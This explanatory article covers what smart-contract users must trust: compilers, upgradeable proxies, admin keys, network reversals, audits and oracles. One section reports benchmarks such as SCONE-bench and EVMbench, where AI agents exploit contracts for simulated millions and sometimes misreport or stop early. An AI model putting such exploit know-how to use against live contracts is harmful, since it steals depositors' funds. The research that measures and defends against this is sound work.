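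Comparing the results from several services is easier. Hardhat and Foundry, two popular programming tools, now send source code to both Etherscan and Sourcify by default. But agreement between services is good evidence only if they check the code separately. Sourcify, Blockscout and Routescan have shared a database of verified contracts since 2025. This makes the source code harder to lose, but it could spread one member's mistake to the others, as happened in the audit when Blockscout relied on Sourcify. The services may also all use the same faulty compiler.

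Reproducible builds help people detect a doctored compiler. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. Source verification applies this idea to contracts, and people can apply it to the compiler too. If several people build the compiler from its source and get a file that differs from the official download, someone has tampered with the download or made a mistake. Repeating a build requires a record of the tools used. On Sui, another blockchain, some published programs don't record the compiler version, and Sui's *Source Verification* suggests starting with the release that was current when the program was published.

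This test could miss Thompson's attack if everyone built the compiler with the same doctored tool. But the Solidity compiler is a C++ program, so two people could build it with unrelated C++ compilers and compile the same contract with each build. Any difference in the bytecode would be a warning. The computer scientist David Wheeler developed a related test, called diverse double-compiling, for compilers that compile themselves.

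None of this would have caught the Vyper bug, because the mistake was in the compiler's source code and every untampered build contained it. A verified compiler could have prevented it, since such a compiler comes with a mathematical proof that compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the standard example. The proof requires an exact definition of what code in the language means, and Vyper's developers announced after the attack that they planned to write one.

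The remaining option is to read the bytecode itself, using a decompiler to turn it into rough pseudocode without the original names and comments. This works even if the compiler did not translate the source code faithfully. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* describes how investigators used decompiled code on the day of the attack. They saw that the function for adding assets checked storage slot 0 for its lock, while the function for removing them checked slot 2.

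Only an expert would spot something like that, and a contract's author can make this harder. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* reports that an analysis tool failed to reach more than a tenth of the code in 4.2% of the closed-source contracts, and treats this as a sign of deliberate obfuscation. Those contracts held over $37 million in August 2025.

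## Who can replace the code or overturn its result

The borrower can read the loan's source code, confirm that the network executed it, and still find next month that different rules apply to her ether. Many contracts include a way to replace their own rules. Even when the rules are fixed, some people may be able to reverse the result.

### A fixed address with replaceable code

Because deployed bytecode can't change, developers who want to be able to fix a contract later split it in two. Users deal with a proxy contract, which keeps the same address and holds all the money and records. The rules are in a second contract, called the logic contract. For the loan, the proxy might look like this:

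```
stored in the proxy:
    logic = address A
    admin = address K
    debt  = 1500

function upgrade(new):        // admin only
    logic = new
any other call:
    run the code at logic, using this contract's storage and money
```

Each stored value occupies a numbered storage slot. The proxy has no `liquidate` function, so when the lender calls `liquidate`, the proxy's catch-all function runs instead. It reads address A from its slot and executes `DELEGATECALL`, an instruction that runs the code at A as if it belonged to the proxy. The code therefore reads the debt of 1,500 from the proxy's storage, sells the proxy's ether and sets the debt to zero. The storage at A doesn't change.

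To replace the rules, a developer deploys a new logic contract at address B, and the holder of the admin key sends one transaction that replaces the stored address A with B. The next call runs the code at B. *EVMPatch* (2020) points out that nobody has to move any data and users keep calling the same address, so they may not notice the change.

Both of the borrower's checks still pass afterwards. The proxy's bytecode still matches its published source code, since neither has changed. Every node that re-runs the transaction will confirm that B's code was the right code to run, because the slot contained B. If B uses 1.7 where A used 1.5, she can lose her ether under a rule she never read, even though the record contains no error.

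*Not so immutable* (Salehi, Clark and Mannan, 2022) describes a variation on this design in which many proxies look up the logic address in a single shared contract, so one change replaces the rules for all of them. In another variation, the upgrade function is part of the logic contract, and a new version that leaves it out makes the rules permanent. A contract without a proxy can also have adjustable parts. The loan's 1.5 could be a stored number that the admin can overwrite. The lending service Compound keeps its interest-rate formulas in separate contracts that its main contract can replace.

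### What the borrower has to look up

The most common standard for proxies, ERC-1967, reserves one slot for the logic address and another for the admin's address. Anyone can read these slots through a node, or get a Merkle proof of their contents. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), which is about the bridges that carry assets between blockchains, includes a checklist for this kind of inspection. Most of it works for a loan as well:

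| What to find out | Where to look | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logic address | The proxy's logic slot | No published source code at that address |
| Admin | The proxy's admin slot, then the owner of any contract found there | An ordinary account, which a single key controls |
| Time delay | The minimum delay in the contract that carries out upgrades | No delay, or someone who can skip it |
| Signers | The admin wallet's list of signers and the number who must approve | A low number, or signers who also control other parts of the system |

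Finding the admin can take several steps. The borrower first asks a node for the code at the admin's address. If there is none, the admin is an ordinary account, and whoever has its private key can replace the rules immediately. If there is code, the admin is another contract, and she must find out who controls it. It may be a multi-signature wallet, which acts only when, say, three of five listed keys have signed. This protects her from one rogue or careless signer, but Salehi and colleagues warn that the blockchain doesn't show whether the five keys belong to five people.

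The admin can also be a contract that carries out the result of a vote. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which each governance token carries one vote and people can trade the tokens, so a buyer with enough money can buy control of the rules. Descriptions of who is in charge can mislead even specialists. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) first classified an emergency pause at the lending service Aave as a collective decision, then corrected this because a small group called the Guardian had ordered the pause before the wider discussion.

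Salehi and colleagues traced the admins of 7,470 upgradeable contracts active between September 2020 and July 2021. A single key controlled 48% of them, and recognised multi-signature wallets controlled another 13%. The rest had voting systems or arrangements the researchers couldn't classify, including some unfamiliar multi-signature wallets. These figures are five years old, and practice may have improved since.

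A time delay helps a borrower most if she is paying attention. If every upgrade must wait seven days after its announcement on the blockchain, she can see the change from 1.5 to 1.7 and repay her 1,500 tokens before it takes effect. But the delay also prevents the admin from reacting quickly. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) observes that the admin cannot adjust a lending contract's settings in response to a market crash that is shorter than the delay. It suggests combining a long delay with emergency powers that can only make the settings stricter. This would suit the lender, but a stricter setting could trigger the borrower's liquidation, so she should check whether the emergency powers include the collateral ratio.

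### How much of Ethereum is replaceable

Estimates of how common upgradeable contracts are on Ethereum vary widely. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined 44 million contracts and found that 3% were upgradeable proxies, of which 0.34% had changed their code. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2% of 50.8 million contracts were proxies, and concluded that 32.2% of a sample of 385 proxies were built for upgrading. The others in the sample forward calls to a fixed address, often because a small forwarder is cheaper to deploy than another full copy of a program. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 583 of 32,186 proxies, or 1.81%, had changed their logic contract.

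The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. If 14.2% of contracts are proxies and 32.2% of those are upgradeable, then 4.6% of all contracts are upgradeable, which isn't far from 3%. Qasse and colleagues looked for seven recognised designs, while Ebrahimi and colleagues identified proxies by their behaviour, so it makes sense that the second method found more.

The two figures for actual upgrades have different denominators. Liu and colleagues started with proxies that had published source code and kept those that returned their current logic address. Qasse and colleagues started with a much larger population, in which most contract versions had received no transactions after the one that created them. Their 0.34% still comes to about 4,500 contracts. They relied on the notices that contracts emit when they change their code, so they would have missed upgrades that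 produced none. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) adds that most research overlooks upgrades made without a conventional proxy, so these figures are probably too low.

Counting contracts is a poor way to measure how common upgradeability is, because programs create so many contracts. According to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025), 11 contracts had deployed half of all contracts live in 2024. The marketplace OpenSea gave each user a separate proxy, and about 1.5 million of these depend on a single master key. That is more than 3% of 44 million contracts, so the way a study counts one company's copies could double or halve its result. Salehi and colleagues grouped such copies, reducing 1.4 million proxies to about 13,000 separate systems, of which 8,225 (63%) were upgradeable.

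The share of money behind replaceable code matters more to the borrower than the share of contracts, but there is no good estimate of it. Qasse's doctoral thesis *Immutable Yet Mutable* (2024) reports that the upgradeable 3% held over 3.3 billion dollars. Turning this into a percentage would require a reliable figure for total value locked, which is everything deposited in smart contracts. Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues are still arguing for a standard way to calculate that figure in *How is Total Value Locked Computed in Decentralized Finance?*.

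Indirect evidence suggests that the share is well above 3%. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people use proxies more actively than other contracts. Liu and colleagues examined 42 contracts targeted in 27 major attacks, which caused total losses of more than two billion dollars, and found that 15 were upgradeable proxies. Attackers choose targets that hold a lot of money, so the sample is biased toward such contracts, but this bias is useful for the borrower's purposes.

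Salehi and colleagues point out that if someone can upgrade the contracts on Ethereum that check a rollup's results, every contract on the rollup is upgradeable in practice, whatever its own code allows. The Block's *Ethereum L2 ecosystem loses momentum as TVL drops to 2-year low* (2026) put the value locked on such networks at about 5 billion dollars in July 2026. Very few rollups have removed their councils' power to override, so most of that money is probably controlled by replaceable code.

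### When the authority falls into the wrong hands

Bent Finance, an investment service, had an upgradeable proxy whose admin was a single key. Someone used that key to install a logic contract that moved $12 million to their own account, then installed a clean version to hide the theft. A user who looked up the logic address the next day would have found nothing wrong with the code. Salehi and colleagues report that no one ever confirmed whether the thief was an outsider or an employee.

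Requiring several signatures makes this harder, but signers can approve something they don't understand. In February 2025 thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in ether from the exchange Bybit, which kept it in a multi-signature wallet that was also a proxy. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer. But the transaction they signed overwrote the address of the wallet's logic contract, and the new logic let the thieves empty the wallet without further signatures.

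The attackers of Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, directly targeted the people who worked on it. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited over a million dollars of their own to seem credible. They then obtained pre-signed approvals from Drift's Security Council, the group with administrative powers over the exchange. On 1 April 2026 they used the council's powers to make a worthless token, whose price they had already inflated, acceptable as collateral and to remove the limits on withdrawals. They took about 285 million dollars, more than half of what users had deposited, in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes.

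The Drift attackers changed settings without replacing any code. The code allowed administrators to make these changes, so a user who had checked only whether the code could be replaced would have missed the danger. At both Bybit and Drift, the approvals were valid under the blockchain's rules, and re-running the transactions would have confirmed them.

Upgrades can go wrong even if nobody steals or misuses a key. In April 2024 attackers took about 300,000 dollars from Pike Finance through a bug, and its developers installed a corrected logic contract. As Liu and colleagues explain, the new version included extra variables that changed the order of the storage slots. The old contract had recorded in one slot that its setup was complete, but the new code checked a different slot, which held no such record. Another attacker then ran the setup again, became the administrator, installed malicious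 code and took 1.6 million dollars.

In *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) scanned 60 million contracts and found 15 whose upgrade functions did not properly check who was calling them, which could let anyone take over the contracts.

### When the network reverses the outcome

A contract that has no admin key still runs on a network, and the people who run the network can agree to override it. The best-known example is The DAO, the investment fund whose organisers had declared that its code was the whole agreement. It raised ether worth 150 million dollars in 2016. Its code contained a re-entrancy bug like the one that the Vyper compiler later introduced at Curve, except that at The DAO the mistake was in the source code. In simplified form, the faulty part did this:

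```
function withdraw():
    send balance[caller] to caller
    balance[caller] = 0
```

Suppose the caller is a contract with a recorded balance of 100 ether. The first line sends it 100 ether, which starts the caller's code, and that code calls `withdraw` again. The second line hasn't run yet, so the recorded balance is still 100 and the fund pays out another 100. After twenty rounds the caller has 2,000 ether. Swapping the two lines would have prevented this, because the recorded balance would already have been zero at the second call.

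The attacker drained about 50 million dollars, though some accounts put it at 60 million or more. The stolen ether couldn't leave the fund's contracts immediately, which gave the community time to argue. The Ethereum Foundation proposed a change to the network's software that would undo the theft. Most participants adopted it, and the investors got their ether back. Others objected on principle and kept running the old software, so the blockchain split in two. The attacker's transfer still stands on the version without the change, now called Ethereum Classic, as Rodrigues notes.

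The majority had changed F, the set of rules in the formula for checking a block. Anyone who re-ran The DAO's bytecode under the old rules would have reached the state recorded on Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's state was correct only under a new rule the community had written for this one case. Re-running the code could therefore show a user which outcome followed from which rules, but it couldn't determine which rules other people would accept.

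Salehi and colleagues knew of no other reversal of this kind on Ethereum up to 2022. That reversal needed public agreement among a great many people and still split the network. Some other blockchains have fewer participants to persuade. In May 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in a shared software library to take over 220 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, according to *USCSA* (2025). Sui's validators censored the attackers on the victims' behalf by refusing to process transactions from the attackers' addresses, which froze much of the money.

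On a rollup, a reversal can be a matter of minutes once the decision is made. After the theft of about 292 million dollars from Kelp DAO in April 2026, the thieves moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. On 21 April Arbitrum's Security Council took 30,766 ether, worth about 71 million dollars, out of an account that the thieves controlled. Mondaq describes how it worked:

1. The council upgraded the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a temporary function that could send a transaction in another account's name without its private key.
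2. It used this function to transfer the ether to an address controlled by the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation in which holders of Arbitrum's token vote.
3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps were in a single Ethereum transaction, so either all of them would happen or none would. The network didn't stop or split, and users had no warning. A council member said that the decision had followed long technical, ethical and political debates, and law enforcement had also contributed. Only the Arbitrum DAO can decide to release the money.

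Salehi and colleagues had already written in 2022 that a rollup could undo a theft by upgrading its contract on Ethereum, without the disruption of a fork. The council's power may extend further than the borrower expects, because the thieves' ether was in an ordinary account, not a smart contract. Even a majority of Ethereum's validators can't spend from such an account without its key, but Arbitrum's council could, and the function it used on the thieves' account would have worked equally well on the borrower's.

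### What a fixed contract protects, and what it preserves

If nobody can replace the loan's code, the borrower doesn't need to worry about a stolen key, a dishonest developer or deceived signers. A government or a wealthy investor can't pressure the developers into changing her terms either, because the developers have no power to change them. Many developers consider upgradeability a defect for reasons like these.

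But a mistake in a fixed contract can't be corrected. In 2017 a flaw in a multi-signature wallet made by the company Parity locked up ether worth over 150 million dollars. Qasse describes the loss as permanent because nobody could reverse it. The victims had no admin to turn to, and Ethereum's community didn't intervene as it had for The DAO. Liu and colleagues also argue that the owners of the 15 upgradeable contracts in their list of attack victims could easily have installed protective patches, which a fixed contract doesn't allow.

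It is less clear how often upgrades make contracts safer. Qasse found that 38% of the upgrades she studied reduced the number of known vulnerabilities, while 62% left existing problems in place or added new ones. The most common problems on her list included wasteful use of gas and functions with the wrong visibility setting, and many of these would never cost a user their deposit. Even so, the results show that a borrower shouldn't assume the next version will be better than the one they read.

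Developers can partly avoid the choice by publishing each new version at a new address and letting users decide whether to move. The exchange Uniswap works this way, and when Salehi and colleagues wrote, its first two versions were still running alongside the third. A borrower can keep the terms she agreed to for as long as she wants, but she also keeps the old version's bugs until she learns of the new one, repays her loan and opens another there. Li and colleagues found that tokens from many abandoned contracts were still for sale on exchanges, where buyers might not know that a replacement existed.

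## Whether reading the code shows what it will do

Suppose the borrower has the right source code, and nobody can replace the contract or reverse its results. She may still want to know what instructions the code contains, what the program will do on every possible input (including prices and sequences of calls that nobody has tried), and whether that is what she and the lender meant.

Reading the code answers the first question, but the other two are harder, even for specialists. In January 2026 the Truebit project lost about 26 million dollars because its pricing formula, though mathematically correct, was implemented in a way that miscalculated prices only for very large orders.

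### How Truebit's price fell to zero

Truebit offers computation services for Ethereum. One of its contracts sold the project's token, TRU, for ether and also bought it back. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026), by a blockchain security company, reconstructs the two prices. For an order of n tokens they were:

```
cost   = (100*n*n*reserve + 200*supply*n*reserve) / (25*supply*supply)
refund = reserve*n / supply
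```

The reserve is the ether the contract holds, and the supply is the number of TRU in existence. Buying tokens equal to 1% of the supply would cost about 8% of the reserve, and returning them would refund only about 1% of it. With ordinary arithmetic, every order costs more than its refund, so nobody can profit by buying tokens and immediately returning them.

But a computer has limited room for each number. In a machine that allows 8 bits per number, the largest is 255, and the count then starts again from 0, like a car's odometer. Suppose a program on this machine adds 200 and 100 and divides the sum by 100 to get a price, dropping any fraction:

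| | Correct | With wrap-around |
|---|---|---|
| 200 + 100 | 300 | 44 |
| Sum divided by 100 | 3 | 0 |

Ethereum's limit is 2^256, a 78-digit number, but calculations can exceed it by accident because contracts count tokens in tiny fractions. Truebit's supply of about 162 million TRU was therefore a 27-digit number. The cost formula multiplies two numbers of about that length by the reserve, which had 22 digits, and then by 100 or 200. In the attack, both halves of the sum were below the limit, but their total was just above it. After the wrap-around and the division, the cost came to about 0.00026 of the smallest unit of ether, which the program rounded down to zero. The attacker got the tokens for free and sold them back to the contract at the usual rate. The contract lost 8,535 ether in a single transaction.

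Truebit's developers used version 0.6.10 of the Solidity compiler, which lets a sum that is too large wrap around without warning. Since version 0.8, the compiler has added a check that makes the transaction fail instead. The same line of addition can therefore behave differently depending on the compiler version. BlockSec's reconstruction shows protected addition elsewhere in the contract, so the developers probably knew of the danger and missed one place.

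The contract had been running for nearly five years. Its source code wasn't public, according to BlockSec, Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* and the security company Halborn, so Truebit isn't an example of many outside readers missing a flaw. But its developers could read the source code, and the flaw remained. Keeping the source code private didn't protect the money either, because bytecode is always public, and BlockSec explained the bug from decompiled bytecode within six days of the attack.

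The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because a human process is itself a security feature. Truebit supports his view, since a clerk asked to hand over a fortune in tokens for nothing would have called a manager.

### Proving a property for every input

Testing runs a program on a few chosen inputs, while formal verification treats the inputs as unknowns and tries to prove a statement, called a property, about all of them. A list of properties is called a specification.

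`liquidate` should never try to pay out more than the loan contract holds. While the loan is open, the contract holds 1 ether and no tokens, so `liquidate` can pay out only the p tokens that the sale brings in. A tester might try p = 2,200 and p = 1,800, and both would work.

A verification tool treats p as an unknown and turns the program and the property into equations and inequalities. A second program, called a solver, then looks for any value of p that breaks the property. Here it could return p = 1,400. The contract would then have to send the lender 1,500 tokens but have only 1,400, so the whole transaction, including the sale, would fail. The ten lines looked reasonable, but if ether crashed quickly, this bug would prevent the lender from liquidating the loan until the price recovered.

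The repair is to send the lender either the debt or the proceeds, whichever is smaller. The proof then has two cases:

```
p at least 1500:  lender gets 1500, borrower gets p - 1500, total p
p below 1500:     lender gets p,    borrower gets 0,        total p
```

Every price falls into one of these cases, and the total never exceeds p, so the property holds for all inputs. Proofs about real contracts are much harder, because users can call many functions in any order and the contract may call others whose code isn't available to the tool. The tool then needs simplifying assumptions, or it runs out of time without an answer. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler works correctly, which was not true at Curve.

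However, nobody has proved that the specification is complete. Suppose the lender adapts the program for a hundred borrowers, with a separate debt for each but all the ether in one pool. A borrower who has already repaid calls `repay` again. Her debt is zero, so she pays nothing, and the contract sends her 1 ether that belongs to someone else. The contract still hasn't paid out more than it holds, so the theft doesn't violate the specified property.

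A second property, that the contract always holds 1 ether for each open loan, would expose this flaw, but someone has to think of it first. Even then, a contract that liquidated at 1.7 times the debt would satisfy both properties, although the borrower agreed to 1.5. With formal verification, she therefore has to read the specification instead of the program. This still helps, because a good specification can be much shorter and clearer.

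At Truebit, it would have been enough to specify that nobody can return tokens for more ether than they just paid for them. The mathematical formulas satisfy this property, but the bytecode doesn't. A tool that modelled Ethereum's 256-bit numbers could have found the difference, if it could handle the large multiplications.

Language models can also write properties for contracts. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that PropertyGPT, a system that does this, found 12 previously unknown flaws.

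### How well auditors and automated tools find bugs

Many projects pay for an audit, in which outside experts look for flaws before the contract goes live. Others hold contests on sites such as Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period. By its own count, the audit company OpenZeppelin (2026) has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in over 900 audits, or about 11 per audit. The count includes minor flaws as well as serious ones, but it suggests that developers miss a lot even in code they know well.

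Measuring what auditors miss is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of a contract's flaws to compare with their report. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) observe in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that costly attacks remain common despite contests and professional audits.

Auditors also report flaws that don't exist. OpenZeppelin reviewed part of EVMbench, a collection of serious flaws from 40 audits that OpenAI and two partners published as a test for AI systems. It found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. In one case, auditors claimed that a subtraction would wrap around, but the developers, unlike Truebit's, had used a compiler version that prevents this. In another, auditors claimed that a user could cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract rejects the second cancellation. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it benefits from the conclusion that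 benchmarks need expert review, but anyone can check its objections against the code.

Automated tools take several approaches. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, collected 83 sets of auditing instructions that people had written for AI agents. Only 19 relied on specialised analysis tools:

| Method | How it looks for flaws | Sets of instructions using it |
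|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Searches the code for known bad patterns without running it | 19 |
| Symbolic execution | Follows paths through the program with unknowns as inputs | 12 |
| Fuzzing | Runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs | 7 |
| Formal verification | Tries to prove stated properties | 6 |

The instructions concentrated on classic faults such as re-entrancy and rounding errors, and far fewer covered vote manipulation or the abuse of very short loans. This probably reflects a general limit of searching for patterns. Re-entrancy looks much the same in every contract, but a mistake in one project's business rules may not resemble any pattern already in a tool.

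### AI agents as readers of contracts

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read and write source code. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools that let it run programs, see the results and try again. In a December 2025 study published by the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money agents could steal from smart contracts.

Their test, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from before the attack, and had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it. An agent succeeded if its balance on the copy grew by at least 0.1 of the chain's own currency. Ten models, with eight attempts each, exploited 207 of the contracts and stole a simulated 550 million dollars.

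Because a model might have read about an old attack during training, the researchers also looked separately at 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. Together, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the share of contracts exploited is the steadier measure of skill.

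The third experiment used contracts with no known flaws. From 9.4 million recent contracts on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum, the researchers kept the 2,849 tokens that people were trading and that had verified source code and at least 1,000 dollars available on exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scanned them once, and both agents found two unknown flaws worth 3,694 dollars in total. GPT-5's scan cost 3,476 dollars in usage fees, or 1.22 dollars per contract. That left a profit of 109 dollars per flaw before other expenses, though the filters were crude and the contracts small.

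Both flaws were omissions. One contract had a public function for estimating rewards, and its developers had left out the keyword `view`, which stops a function from changing records. Each estimate therefore credited the caller with extra tokens. Someone reading the function's name and formula could easily have assumed it only did a calculation. The other contract didn't check who was entitled to certain fees, so anyone could claim them. The researchers found no way to contact its developer, and four days later a real attacker took about $1,000.

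OpenAI's EVMbench followed in February 2026. It tests how well AI agents find flaws, repair them, and exploit them on a private blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores at launch as 45.6% for finding, 41.5% for repairing and 72% for exploiting. The current version of OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 flaws, down from 120, and an exploit score of 71%. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model six months earlier, exploited 33.3%. OpenAI noticed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one.

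Scores for finding flaws have risen quickly since then:

| Test | Model | Listed flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% |
| Gao and colleagues, models available in late May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% |
| The same | GPT-5.5 | 65.8% |
| The same, with the 83 sets of instructions available | GPT-5.5 | 80.8% |

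The instructions helped GPT-5.5 so much partly because it used them. It opened at least one in each of the 40 audits, while Opus 4.8 never opened any. All these scores may be too high, because most of the audits were public before the models' training ended.

Peng and colleagues avoided that problem by testing agents on 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested was released. The best agent found 65% of the flaws. Five agents then had six hours per contract to turn the flaw into a profitable attack, and all 110 attempts failed. The paper concludes that agents can't replace human judgement, though Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells audits.

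The earlier finding about exploitation was soon outdated. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts from attacks reported after all of the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. These included Truebit's contract, which only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, exploited. Anthropic's test used different contracts from the earlier one and allowed eight attempts at each, so newer models account for only part of the difference in results. Anthropic was also testing its own products.

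### Who benefits from a better reader

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin said he hoped language models would check code for ordinary users. This would fill a gap in the guarantee, since most people who are free to read a contract's source code can't understand it. A scan with GPT-5 costs $1.22, which a borrower about to hand over $2,500 worth of ether could easily afford.

An attacker can buy the same scan. Suppose a contract has three serious flaws, the average in EVMbench, and an agent has an 81% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the developer has a 53% chance of finding all three. An attacker who needs just one has a 99% chance of finding it, although he still has to exploit it.

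The borrower is in a better position than the developer because she doesn't have to repair anything, and a single real flaw is reason enough to keep her ether elsewhere. But she has to work out which warnings to believe. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 reported 293 flaws in EVMbench's 40 projects, or about seven per project, and only a third matched a listed flaw. Some of the others may be real flaws the human auditors missed, but OpenAI admits that it has no reliable way to tell. Every project in the test also contained at least one serious flaw, so the scores don't show how an agent would judge a sound contract. If an agent reported as many flaws in sound contracts as in flawed ones, its warnings wouldn't help her choose between them.

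Agents can also give false reassurance. One EVMbench project had two flaws in how it checked signatures, and none of the 26 agent set-ups that Peng and colleagues tried found either. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the part containing one of the flaws and marked that part as secure.

Developers already have too many warnings to deal with. HackenProof, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). HackenProof uses AI to sort most of them. The team behind Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, now makes researchers destroy one unit of Solana's currency with each report they want considered for a reward.

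Attackers have less trouble with false alarms, because they can try each idea on a private copy of the blockchain and discard the failures. The borrower's software could do the same and warn her only when an attack worked. This would remove most false alarms about theft, but it wouldn't reveal that the contract has no function for adding collateral, or that 1.7 is a worse term for her than 1.5. A language model could explain such things in plain words, and this may be the most useful thing it could do for her, but EVMbench and SCONE-bench don't test it.

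Some researchers now treat published source code as part of the danger. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose publishing the source code but placing extra contracts between it and the contract's address, so that the connection is harder to follow. They tested three agents on 387 contracts with known flaws. The agents correctly identified the cause in 23.5% of cases without the extra contracts and in 6.6% with them.

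The project's auditors would receive a map of the connections, but a borrower who wanted to check the contract without asking permission would not, nor would the software reading it for her. Huang and colleagues accept that independent analysts would have more work to do, and say that they aim to make large-scale scanning resource-intensive. But the borrower depends on the direct link between address and source code, so protecting the developer this way would take away part of her guarantee.

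Even a reliable scan goes out of date, because a contract's bytecode may stay the same for years while the agents that read it improve every few months. Most of the models that Anthropic tested in May 2026 failed to exploit Truebit's contract in eight attempts, and a borrower who had relied on one of them might have concluded that the contract was safe. If nobody can replace a contract's code, its users can respond to a newly discovered flaw only by withdrawing their money before an attacker takes it.

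## What the code must take on trust from outside

A contract with no bugs can still sell the borrower's ether when it shouldn't. Suppose ether trades at 2,500 dollars, but the oracle reports 2,000. Her debt is 1,500 tokens, so the true ratio of collateral to debt is 167%, but the contract computes 133%. Because that is below 150%, the `require` line allows the sale. Every node that re-runs the transaction gets the same result because they all read the same false price.

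Her loss depends on how the contract sells the ether. The ten-line program sells it on the market for about 2,500 tokens, pays the lender 1,500 and gives her 1,000, so she loses her ether but little of her wealth. Many real contracts instead let whoever triggers the liquidation buy the collateral at the oracle's price. That person would pay 2,000 for ether worth 2,500, leaving her 500 dollars poorer.

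Something similar happened at the lending service Aave on 10 March 2026. An automated system run by Chaos Labs sent its first update to a contract that caps the price of wstETH, a token representing staked ether. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, the system couldn't raise a reference ratio far enough, because the contract let it rise by at most 3% every three days, but the system set the accompanying date as if it had. The resulting price was about 2.85% too low. An error of that size would have put the borrower's ether at 2,429 dollars, well above her threshold. Other people had thinner margins, and liquidators took about 26 million dollars in collateral from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). Aave promised compensation.

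LlamaRisk, which reviews risks for Aave, complained that outsiders could see updates arrive on the blockchain but couldn't inspect the program that produced them. Aave's users could read the contract's source code, but the faulty calculation ran on someone else's computer.

### How oracles arrive at a price

Chainlink, a widely used oracle network, collects prices from several reporters. Suppose four of them submit 2,498, 2,500, 2,501 and 2,503, and a fifth submits 1,200 because of a fault or a bribe. The average is about 2,240, which would trigger the borrower's liquidation, but the median, or middle value, is 2,500. An attacker would need to control three of the five reporters to pull the median down to a false price.

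Using several reporters helps only if they get their information separately. If five reporters all copy the same website, they are hardly better than one. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) looked at Chainlink feeds during a wave of liquidations on 10 October 2025 and found that the share of identical reports ranged from 15% for one price to about 90% for another. Identical reports may come from a shared source, but they may also just mean that the price was steady.

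An oracle can also read the price from an exchange on the blockchain. Many such exchanges are pools, contracts that hold two assets and trade one for the other. Take a pool with 1,000 ether and 2,500,000 dollar tokens. Its price is the second number divided by the first, or 2,500, and its code keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Anyone who sells ether to the pool therefore lowers the price. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give formulas for how much an attacker must sell and how much he loses by it. To push the price from 2,500 to 2,000, a factor of 1.25, they give (ignoring fees):

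```
ether to sell = 1000 * (sqrt(1.25) - 1)                   = about 118
loss = 2500000 * (sqrt(1.25) + 1/sqrt(1.25) - 2)          = about 31,000
```

The attacker hands over ether worth about 295,000 dollars and receives about 264,000 tokens. If he makes 500 dollars from each loan like the borrower's, he needs at least 63 such loans to profit.

That calculation assumes he can't undo the trade. If he pushes the price down, liquidates the loans and buys his ether back within one transaction, nobody else can trade in between, and he loses little more than the pool's fees. He doesn't need his own money, because some contracts offer flash loans, which a user takes out and repays in the same transaction.

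Time-averaged prices are a defence against this. With an average over 30 minutes, or 150 blocks, one block at a price near zero lowers the result by less than 17 dollars. The attacker could bring the average down to 2,000 dollars by holding the price at 1,250 for 60 blocks, but that takes 12 minutes, during which other traders would be buying his cheap ether.

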